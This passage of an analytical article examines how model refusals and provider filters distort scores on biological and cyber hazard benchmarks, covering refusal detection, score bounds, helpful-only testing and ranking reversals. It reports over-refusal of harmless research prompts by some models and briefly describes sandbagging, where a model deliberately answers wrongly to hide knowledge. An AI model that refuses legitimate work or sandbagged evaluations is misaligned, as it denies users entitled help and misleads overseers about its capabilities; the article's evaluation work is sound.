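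Meta does not say whether it counted these refusals as wrong or left them out. They most likely scored zero, because Meta used a language model to extract answers from badly formatted replies before scoring, and a refusal contains no answer to extract. If so, the last column of the table shows what gpt-oss-120b would have scored with the refused questions left out.

| Test | Refusal rate | Published accuracy | Refusal-excluded score |
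|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 0.45% | 61.4% ± 2.1 | 61.7% |
| WMDP biology | 0.63% | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 86.8% |
| WMDP chemistry | 1.72% | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 74.6% |
| Meta's private biology test, one correct option | 3.75% | 76.5% ± 5.3 | 79.5% |
| Meta's private biology test, several correct options | 3.29% | 42.2% ± 8.8 | 43.6% |

On WMDP chemistry, refusals amount to about seven of the 408 questions. If Meta's published score counts them as wrong, leaving them out changes the score by 1.3 points, well inside the margin of 4.3. If the published score already leaves them out, counting them as wrong gives 72.0%, also a difference of 1.3 points. Even on the private test with the highest refusal rate, the difference is 3.0 points, against a margin of 5.3. A reader can therefore use all five scores without knowing how Meta treated refusals, but only because Meta published the refusal rates.

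Excluding refusals could still change which model ranks first. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on WMDP biology, 0.1 points more than gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-120b would lead by 0.4 points if its refusals were excluded. Both leads are well within the margins of error, which are almost two points.

The refusal rates also show that refusals cannot account for gpt-oss-120b scoring about nine points lower than Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP cybersecurity. Even if gpt-oss-120b had answered every refused question correctly, its score would still have been below 62%.

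Meta is less consistent about its private tests. Its text gives refusal rates of 3% to 4% for gpt-oss-120b on both the biology knowledge test and the laboratory protocols test, but its table gives 0% for the protocols test. The table's figures for the two versions of the knowledge test fit that range, so the text probably names the protocols test by mistake.

### How evaluators detect refusals

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Weidener and colleagues used this method in *RefusalBench* on 15 plainly harmful prompts, searching the first 600 characters of each reply and counting empty or blocked replies as refusals. On a sample of 150 items from their main test, the method agreed with a panel of three language models in 97.3% of cases. In all four disagreements, the phrase search missed a hedged refusal that the panel identified.

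This is a good result, though Gringras had much more trouble with keyword detection on longer replies from more complicated systems. Even a small error rate can matter a lot when a model refuses often, because each missed refusal stays in the denominator as a wrong answer. Suppose the phrase search misses 3% of refusals. If a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions and answers 600 correctly, its score with refusals excluded falls from 75% to 74.4%. If it refuses 900 and answers 65 of the other 100 correctly, the score falls from 65% to 51%, because 27 missed refusals are counted with only 100 real answers.

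An evaluator can instead have other language models read each reply. For their main test, Weidener and colleagues used three judge models from companies that had not made the model under test, and took the majority verdict. The judges gave three different labels to only 2% of the replies, and their disagreements were almost always about the kind of refusal, not whether the model had refused. The refusal rate therefore looks stable, although the judges can agree and still be wrong.

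A judge also needs a definition of refusal, and Reflection AI used two in testing its open model Beam. On World Class Biology, Reflection AI counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. On BioTIER, it also counted replies that replaced the requested information with general background or safer alternatives, which would be marked wrong on World Class Biology. On VCT, MBCT and HPCT, it did not classify refusals and marked every response that didn't match the key as incorrect, so a reader cannot tell whether refusals lowered any of those scores.

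Partial refusals can change the rate far more than detection errors do. Weidener and colleagues sorted the replies in their main test into five classes:

| Class | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance, with parts held back | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a different question | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No usable response | 1.3% |

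Direct and indirect refusals together give a refusal rate of 30.2%. Including partial compliance and unusable responses raises it to 47.3%. The increase is much larger for some models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partially complied with 64.3% of the prompts about the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, so its refusal rate on those prompts rises from 17% to 84% when those responses are included.

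Meta saw something similar when gpt-oss-120b attempted Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In several replies, the model gave general advice on how to solve a challenge but did not try to solve it. Meta calls these replies possible "soft refusals" and thinks they may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. Meta's list of refusal rates does not cover Cybench, so readers can't tell how common these replies were.

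Multiple-choice tests leave less room for such replies, but an evaluator still has to decide in advance how to classify them and publish that rule with the refusal rate.

### Why filter blocks need a separate count

Blocks by a provider's filter are usually easier to identify than refusals by the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) recognised blocks from fixed signs. Anthropic's interface gives "refusal" as the reason a reply stopped, while OpenAI and xAI return set messages. The researchers removed the blocked runs, then used a judge model to look for refusals by the tested model itself. Identifying blocks this way is precise, but an evaluator has to update the method whenever a provider changes its messages.

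The benchmark has 107 biology research tasks in which an agent works with data files and tools, so its refusal rates may not apply to exam questions. On the 61 tasks adapted from published research, the filter blocked GPT-5.5 in 40% of runs and the model itself refused in another 4%.

The model had a chance to refuse only in the 60% of runs that the filter let through. It refused in about 7% of those (4/60). If b is the share of questions that the filter blocks and m is the share of the remaining questions that the model refuses, the overall refusal rate is

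r = b + (1 − b)m

For GPT-5.5 this gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.067, or 44%. Without the filter, the rate might still be above 7%, because the model might have refused the blocked tasks more often than the others.

Changing the prompt can change how often the model itself refuses without changing how often the filter blocks it. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, without carrying it out. In one set-up, the filter again blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the research tasks, but the model itself refused 20% of all tasks. Similarly, an instruction to answer with a letter probably reduces the model's own refusals but not the filter's blocks.

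Evaluators need separate counts of filter blocks and model refusals to decide how to handle them. If most are filter blocks, the provider can switch off the filter for a test of knowledge, as OpenAI did for SecureBio. If most are model refusals, switching off the filter will recover few answers. The combined rate is the right one for a test of what customers can get, since a customer gets no answer in either case.

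The balance between refusals from the model and refusals from filters varies by model. LatchBio later ran the same benchmark on a version of xAI's Grok 4.6 and concluded that its refusals came mainly from the model. That version had also improved considerably on earlier versions of Grok 4.6.

A model's filters can change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had added blocks to its API. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the test date and the filter settings.

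### The range of possible scores

The refusal rate also lets a reader calculate the range of possible full-test scores described earlier, which runs from C/N to (C + R)/N. The upper limit is the count-as-wrong score plus the refusal rate:

(C + R)/N = C/N + r

Economists call limits of this kind Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who studied what incomplete data can show without assumptions about the missing part. These are the ranges for some models discussed so far:

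| Model and test | Refusal rate | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on WMDP chemistry | 1.7% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Beam on World Class Biology | 4.9% | 37.9% | 42.8% |
| A model with 600 correct answers and 200 refusals on 1,000 questions | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 on HPCT | 35% | About 42% | About 77% |
| Claude Opus 4 on HPCT | Over 90% | Below 10% | Above 90% |

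The chemistry row assumes that Meta counted refusals as wrong. The GPT-5.4 row assumes a refusal-excluded score of 65%, because SecureBio's assessment shows only that the score was higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7%. Reflection AI published all three numbers for Beam: 37.9% accuracy, a 4.9% refusal rate and 39.8% accuracy with refusals excluded. World Class Biology is a free-text test, but the arithmetic is the same.

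Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose an evaluator will require extra safeguards for any model able to score above 70% on the full test. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly and refuses 20% could score at most 60%, so it doesn't need the extra safeguards. A model that answers 60% correctly and refuses 20% could score above or below the limit. In general, the evaluator can decide from the range only if the score with refusals counted as wrong is already above the limit, or if adding the refusal rate to that score would not bring it above the limit.

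Comparisons between models have the same problem. GPT-5.4 could have scored anything from about 42% to 77% on the full HPCT, and GPT-5.5's 64.7% lies inside that range. Even if GPT-5.4's refusal-excluded score were 95%, its lowest possible score would be about 62%, so the published figures can't establish that it knows more than GPT-5.5. For Opus 4, the range covers almost the whole scale. SecureBio marks such scores with a warning, but readers can use the range to judge how uncertain each score is.

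These ranges do not include sampling error, which the evaluator has to add at both ends. For gpt-oss-120b on WMDP chemistry, a margin of 4.3 points either way widens the range from 73.3–75.0% to roughly 69–79%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the limited number of questions, so a longer test would reduce it. For Opus 4 on HPCT, a longer test with the same refusal rate would leave the range just as wide.

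An evaluator can narrow the range with weaker assumptions than a single score requires. For example, the evaluator could assume that the model would have done at least as well as blind guessing on the refused questions. On a test with one correct option per question, this raises the lower limit to the chance-credited score. For the model with 600 correct answers and 200 refusals on four-option questions, the range shrinks from 60–80% to 65–80%. The range hardly shrinks on multiple-response tests.

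Repeated runs can help more. If a model refuses a question in two runs and answers it in three, the evaluator can assume that it would have done about as well in the other two. Only the questions it refuses in every run remain unknown. If 20% of all responses are refusals but the model refuses only 50 of 1,000 questions in every run, the range of possible scores is 5 points wide instead of 20. The assumption is reasonable because the question and the model are the same each time, but it doesn't narrow the range for a model that refuses the same questions in every run.

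### Refusal rates as a measure of safety

A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a safer model, although publishing the rate encourages readers to treat it as a safety score. Weidener and colleagues show why, using 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group request the same protein-design task and differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins. A model whose refusals depend on the danger of the request should refuse the third kind of target much more often than the human protein.

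They measured this with Youden's J, the refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. J is 1 if a model always refuses on the most dangerous targets and never on the harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses equally often on both.

| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless targets refused | Most dangerous targets refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
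| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts of the 19 models but barely distinguished between harmless and dangerous targets. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, almost entirely because the newer model refused more prompts about harmless proteins. Both versions refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets.

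J also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which prompts are dangerous. Even the prompts with the most dangerous targets included a legitimate research purpose, so a model that answers them is not necessarily unsafe. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J using the 15 plainly harmful prompts instead of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of the harmful prompts, and its J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, the second highest of all the models. But it answered most research questions about dangerous organisms, and whether that is a failure depends on the refusal policy one wants.

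Wintermute and colleagues found that most of their set-ups refused tasks from published research more often than invented tasks with a hidden hazard. Refusal rates on the two kinds of task were also closely correlated (0.91), which suggests that surface wording triggered many of the refusals. The design made this outcome more likely, because the published tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while the hazardous ones lacked such words and their danger was hidden in the data files. The results still show that a model can refuse often and miss real threats.

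*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by giving separate scores for prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 prompts. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public, of which 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern research that could be misused. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some touch on risky subjects. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

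SecureBio ran BioTIER on 52 models. They refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the dangerous prompts, but every model answered at least 75% of the harmless ones, and many answered all of them. The models that refused dangerous prompts most often did somewhat worse on the harmless ones, mostly because they refused questions close to the boundary between the two. Weidener and colleagues, whose harmless prompts asked for detailed protein design, got many more refusals from some models, so how often a model refuses legitimate work apparently depends on which work the test includes.

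Marshall and colleagues treat tests of knowledge and tests of refusal as separate categories, and gpt-oss-120b's refusal rates on the two kinds of test differ widely. Reflection AI found that the model refused 61.3% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. In Meta's tests, it refused 0.63% of the WMDP biology questions and none of the HPCT questions. The two companies used different set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone who judged the model's safeguards by its refusal rate on WMDP would think it had almost none. On a hazard-knowledge benchmark, the refusal rate mainly measures how many answers are missing from the score.

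## Testing a version of the model that does not refuse

A developer can recover the missing answers by giving the test to a version of the model that refuses nothing. R is then zero, so the count-as-wrong score equals the refusal-excluded score, and the evaluator does not have to choose between them. To get close to this, the developer can switch off the filters around the released model or test a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without safety refusals.

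### What each method removes

The refusal rate is b + (1 − b)m, where b is the share of questions the filter blocks and m is the share of the remaining questions that the model itself refuses. Switching off the filter sets b to zero but leaves m, which may rise because the model now also sees the questions the filter used to block. With a helpful-only model and no filter, both b and m should be close to zero.

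Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the versions' refusal rates on Advanced Screening Evasion, an agent task about getting past DNA suppliers' checks.

| Version | Biological safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three production versions | Filters and the model's own refusals | 100% |
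| Filters off, first version | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | The model's own refusals | 100% |
| "Railfree" version | None | 0% |

OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported how rarely the first one refused. These refusal rates come from an agent task and may not apply to exam questions, but they show that a model described as "filters off" can refuse almost nothing or everything. A score that excludes refusals would be undefined for the updated version, while the railfree version scored 69.8%.

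In some cases, the first version also replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping with the task, a form of caution that is not counted in its refusal rate.

A model sold with looser filters can still refuse harmful requests, so it is not a helpful-only model either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable is widely available and has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

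### OpenAI's score that counts refusals as correct

GPT-Rosalind-6 is a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September, but answers more questions about biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports results for both models, taken from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

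On a test of biological-risk knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% when graded on their most frequent answer to each question in 32 attempts, with no credit for refusals.

OpenAI also calculated a score for Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate the ability that safety training may hide. This score was 85.0%, which is above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" biological capability, while 78.3% is below it. With this adjustment, Rosalind-6 passed the threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in the High category.

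Counting refusals as correct gives the highest possible score, (C + R)/N, which is a cautious choice on a hazard test. The published figures do not quite fit this formula, which would give 78.3% + 9.4% = 87.7%. The refusal rate probably covers individual attempts, while the score uses the most common answer to each question.

Comparing the two models also helps estimate how well a model would do on questions it refuses. Rosalind-6 refused 19.8 percentage points fewer questions than Astra and scored 15.0 points higher. If the two did equally well on the questions both answered, and Rosalind-6 refused only questions that Astra also refused, it got about 76% of the extra questions right (15.0/19.8). Astra's accuracy on the questions it answered was about 89% (63.3/70.8). Leaving refusals out would therefore overstate what Astra knows, but counting them as wrong would understate it by much more.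 This estimate is rough because of the mismatch between attempts and most frequent answers.

### Anthropic's use of helpful-only models

Anthropic runs safety tests on both helpful-only and fully trained versions of its models. In July 2026, it reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, which is a result about ability. It also reported that the fully trained model continued to refuse, which is a result about safeguards. The test covered political manipulation rather than hazardous knowledge, but testing both versions would also separate ability from safeguards on a biology exam.

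Anthropic based at least part of its judgement of Claude Mythos 5's biological and chemical risk on a version without safeguards. In June 2026, it concluded that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping to make novel weapons.

Anthropic has also checked its tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from these tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, as well as the final version and a helpful-only version. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This kind of check can show that refusals affected a test, but the evaluator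 still needs a rule for scoring them.

Anthropic has been less clear about VCT, SecureBio's test of practical virology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) shows Claude's score rising from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. The article doesn't say which version of the model Anthropic tested or how it scored refusals. These choices could greatly affect the score of Claude Opus 4, which refused most of the questions on two of SecureBio's other tests.

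### What xAI's model cards leave out

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states a rule in one sentence: "We remove safeguards when assessing dual-use capabilities." xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, repeats it. Both cards give accuracy on WMDP. The Grok 4 results here are for the version offered through xAI's API.

| WMDP subject | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87% | 85.2% |
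| Chemistry | 83% | 77.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 79% | 81.4% |

Neither card says which safeguards xAI removed. Both describe a refusal policy in the system prompt and filters that reject dangerous requests, and xAI could remove either without changing the model. But xAI also trained Grok 4 Fast on examples of correct refusals, and removing the prompt and filters would not undo that training. Its card says xAI tested a "near-final release checkpoint", which suggests the model kept at least some of its refusal training.

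The cards also don't report whether the models refused any WMDP questions or, if they did, how xAI scored the refusals. The Grok 4 Fast card says that the model's dual-use abilities remain below Grok 4's, but Grok 4 Fast scored about two points higher on WMDP cybersecurity. Grok 4 may have refused more questions, or the smaller model may have done better on this test. Each model's refusal rate would help separate these explanations.

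### Google's reliance on benchmarks

Google's handling of refusals matters because its biological-risk assessments have relied heavily on automatically marked questions. Ho and Berg estimated in June 2025 that benchmarks of this kind made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological-risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. They took WMDP biology and chemistry scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google's model card, but did not establish which version Google tested or how it scored refusals.

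### Reasons to test without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards measures its knowledge directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess how it would have done on refused questions. Anthropic similarly lets trusted parties use a model without safeguards to assess its maximum capabilities more accurately. In one of its trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Refusals would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked useful information or was declining to give it.

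SecureBio notes that users may trick a model's filters, and that a provider may turn them off for customers it trusts. In either case, a score that relied on the filters no longer describes the risk.

Developers also change safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. An evaluator who tests only the public product would have to repeat the test after every such change. A measurement of the model's knowledge stays valid as long as the underlying model is the same.

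An evaluator who tested GPT-6 Astra in September and counted refusals as wrong might have reported a score of 63.3%. Less than two months later, OpenAI released the same weights under the name GPT-Rosalind-6, and that version scored 78.3%.

### Why open-weight models need this test

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer's filters apply only if the user installs them. Users can also train the model further, which can change how often it refuses. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

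A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do if it did not refuse. If a test turns out to have missed something, the developer can tighten the filters on a hosted service, but not on copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that safety training can leave a model's hazardous capabilities intact. The audit's own experiments are preliminary because they were run on consumer hardware over a hackathon weekend. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained model provides some direct support for the earlier argument, since its WMDP biology score hardly fell when it learned to refuse more often.

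Some released open models refuse so few multiple-choice questions that testing a helpful-only version would raise the score very little. Meta's refusal table shows this for gpt-oss-120b on WMDP. The same model may refuse much more often on open-ended questions and longer tasks, so the developer still needs a helpful-only version for those.

### Limits of testing without safeguards

Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model, and developers have good reason to guard one closely. Ho and Berg note that independent testers often lack access even to the ordinary version before release, and that developers may find it simpler to run tests themselves. The public then has to trust the developer's results. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but had only four days before delivering its preliminary findings and less than three weeks before its final report.

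The tested version may also differ in ability from the released one. The extra training that makes a model helpful-only can affect more than its refusals, and a partly trained version may lack skills that the final model has. In SecureBio's tests, four pre-release versions of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62% on VCT with refusals excluded, so the difference appears to be small for that model. This is one model on one test, so evaluators should also compare versions of other models, using questions that both versions answer.

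A model that does not refuse may still deliberately give wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. Counting refusals does not detect this, and the model appears to lack knowledge that it has. Anthropic's check for deliberate inaccuracy in the Opus 4.6 tests addresses this problem.

All three production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on the task where the railfree version scored 69.8%, so a score measured without safeguards does not describe what users get.

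### Comparing unsafeguarded scores with public ones

Comparing scores from different kinds of access can be misleading. Suppose one developer tests a helpful-only model, which answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. An outside evaluator tests another developer's model through its public API, where it refuses 200 questions and gets 600 right. If refusals count as wrong, the scores are 70% and 60%, and the first model looks more knowledgeable. But the second model would have scored 75% if it had answered the 200 refused questions and got 150 of them right.

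A public service may also replace a blocked answer with one from another model. When Fable 5.2's filter blocks a biology request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, and blocked cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. If the evaluator doesn't notice, the refusal rate will appear to be zero and the score will combine two models:

score = (1 − b)a + bs

Here b is the share of questions blocked, a is Fable's accuracy on the rest, and s is the substitute's accuracy on the blocked questions. If Fable blocks 40% of a test and gets 80% of the rest right, and the substitute gets 70% of the blocked questions right, the score is 76%, which does not measure either model alone. The evaluator has to record which model answered each question and count the substituted answers as filter blocks.

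How often a model refuses can also depend on when it is tested. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless biology prompts to about 57%. Most of the other models changed little over the month.

Even scores from tests with reduced safeguards may not be comparable, as these VCT results show:

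| Model | VCT score | Questions used | Safeguards | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API version | 60% | Text only | Removed, details not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4, web version | 71% | Text only | Removed, details not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4 Fast | 54.5% | Text only | Removed, details not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | Full set, including images | Filters off | Left out |

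The web version of Grok 4, a 2025 model, scored about ten points higher than a flagship model released more than a year later. This is weak evidence that Grok 4 knows more virology, because the two models took different sets of questions and xAI doesn't say how it scored refusals. xAI also doesn't explain in its card why the web version scored 11 points higher than the API version.

Switching off a model's safeguards does not make its score comparable with other models' scores if other test settings differ. OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on SecureBio's World Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had tested it with web search and the comparison models without it.

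## How the choice of convention changes reported risk and model rankings

Even if every model takes the same test under the same settings, the rule for scoring refusals can determine which one looks most dangerous. Suppose three models take a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Model A refuses 400 and gets 510 of the other 600 right. Model B answers everything and gets 700 right. Model C refuses 50 and gets 475 of the other 950 right.

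| Convention | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-as-wrong score | 51% | 70% | 47.5% | B, A, C |
| With chance credit | 61% | 70% | 48.75% | B, A, C |
| Refusal-excluded score | 85% | 70% | 50% | A, B, C |
| Range of possible full-test scores | 51–91% | 70% | 47.5–52.5% | Only B above C is certain |

Model B has the same score in every row, and Model C's score barely changes. Model A scores 19 points below Model B if refusals count as wrong and 15 points above it if they are left out.

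A forced choice would give A an answer to all 400 refused questions. Assuming its letters match its written answers on the other 600, A scores 83% (830/1,000) and ranks above B if it favours the correct letter on 320 of the 400, but scores 67% and ranks below B if it does so on only 160. The models tie if A gets 190 of the 400 (47.5%) right. Leaving refusals out amounts to assuming that A would get 340 of them right, the same 85% as on the questions it answered.

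### Effects on a danger threshold

Suppose the evaluator treats any model that scores 75% or more as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong, none of the three models reaches this threshold, with or without chance credit. If the evaluator leaves refusals out, A reaches it. With a forced choice, A reaches it if it scores 83% but not if it scores 67%. B and C stay below 75% under every rule.

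Model A's result depends on whether it would answer at least 240 of the 400 refused questions correctly. An evaluator who sees only the scores that count refusals as wrong would clear all three models, although there is good evidence for clearing only two.

If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses a fraction r of the questions can score at most 1 − r. A model that refuses more than a quarter of the test therefore can't reach a 75% threshold. A developer could keep any model below the threshold by training it to refuse more questions, without removing any knowledge.

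An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the range, which is 91% for A. But this can cause false alarms, because a model that refuses every question has an upper end of 100% and would always count as dangerous. Such a result is better treated as a reason to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse than as a finding about the model's knowledge. In a real case, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the company's 80% mark on one biology test only when refusals earned full credit.

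### When two models change places

Let X be a model that is more accurate than Y on the questions each of them answers. X nevertheless ranks below Y when refusals count as wrong if

(1 − r_X)a_X < (1 − r_Y)a_Y

where r is each model's refusal rate and a its refusal-excluded score. If the two refuse equally often, the order can't change. If Y refuses nothing, the condition becomes

r_X > 1 − a_Y/a_X

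For A and B, the right-hand side is 1 − 70/85, or 17.6%. A refuses 40% of the questions, so it drops below B. When two models are almost equally accurate, very few refusals are enough to reverse their ranking. For example, a model with 61% accuracy falls behind one with 60% once it refuses more than 1.6% of the questions.

SecureBio ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 above GPT-5.5 on HPCT with refusals left out. Counting refusals as wrong would put Opus 4 below GPT-5.5, and almost certainly GPT-5.4 too. Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions, so it could not have scored more than 10%. GPT-5.4 answered 65% of the questions and would have needed about 99.5% accuracy on those to match GPT-5.5's 64.7% (64.7/0.65).

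The World Class Bio accuracies for all four models in the table below come from SecureBio's assessment. The last column multiplies each accuracy by the share of questions that model answered.

| Model | Refusal rate | Refusal-excluded score | Count-as-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | About 16% | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 16% | 57.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 16% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
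| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% |

GPT-5.5 ranks fourth when refusals are excluded and second when they are counted as wrong. This may explain why SecureBio calls GPT-5.5's 53.2% the second-highest score on the test and then names three models that did better. If so, the 53.2% may already count refusals as wrong, in which case GPT-5.5's score excluding refusals would be 55.9%, still the lowest of the four.

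When models have similar scores, far fewer refusals can change their ranking. When Reflection AI ran World Class Bio on 13 open models, its own model, Beam, refused 4.9% of the questions. Leaving refusals out instead of counting them as wrong raised Beam's score by 1.9 points and moved it from eighth place to sixth.

Beam also came first on HPCT in the same tests, with 61%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 60.7% and three models at 60%. Reflection AI counted any refusals on this test as wrong and did not record how many there were. If Beam refused nothing, GLM-5.2 would overtake it on the refusal-excluded score by refusing about 0.5% of questions, and the three models at 60% would do so by refusing about 1.6%. Sampling error on 100 questions is much larger than these gaps, so Beam's first place means little however refusals are scored.

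### Published results scored both ways

The clearest published comparison uses medical exams rather than hazard tests. Okonkwo and colleagues scored Claude Fable 5 under both conventions and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, which refused almost nothing.

| Test | Fable 5 refusal rate | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Best other model | Fable 5's place among the four |
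|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% | Fourth, then first |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% | Fourth, then first |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% | First both times |

Fable 5 moves from last to first on MedQA and PubMedQA when its refusals are no longer counted as wrong. Okonkwo and colleagues incorrectly write that this happens on every test where it refused a noticeable share of the questions. On MedXpertQA Text, it was already first with its refusals counted as wrong.

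Their results also suggest how hard the refused MedQA questions were. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. The other three models all answered 215 of the 258 correctly. Since Fable 5 answered only 36 wrongly, it must have refused at least 179 of those 215, which is more than four-fifths of its refusals. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore almost certainly understates what Fable 5 knows.

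Fable 5's first place on MedQA is still uncertain. To match GPT-5's 96.0% on the full test, it would have needed to get about 93% of the refused questions right. On PubMedQA, it would have needed only 58% of the refused questions to match the best other model, so its lead there is more believable.

On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues report that its first diagnosis was right 0.36% of the time, which corresponds to four of the 1,122 cases. They could score only six replies, and counting only those would give 67%. The other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%, so Fable 5 ranks last if unscored cases count as wrong and first if they are left out. Neither figure is a usable measure of its diagnostic ability.

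Vals AI, a company that tests models, used a different rule. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering whenever Fable 5 refused. It also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers were included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The gap can only come from questions that Fable 5 refused, so it must have refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at least 89% of the rest correctly.

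The substitute can also lower a score relative to leaving refusals out. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for the next version on SRE Bench, where substitutes helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 successes) with their help and 10.69% (28 successes) with those tasks counted as failures. Leaving the 195 tasks out gives 41.8% (28/67). Only 16% of the 195 tasks (32) ended in success. This low rate could mean that Fable 5.1 refused the hardest tasks, in which case 41.8% overstates its ability, or that the substitutes were weaker, in which case 41.8% may be about right.

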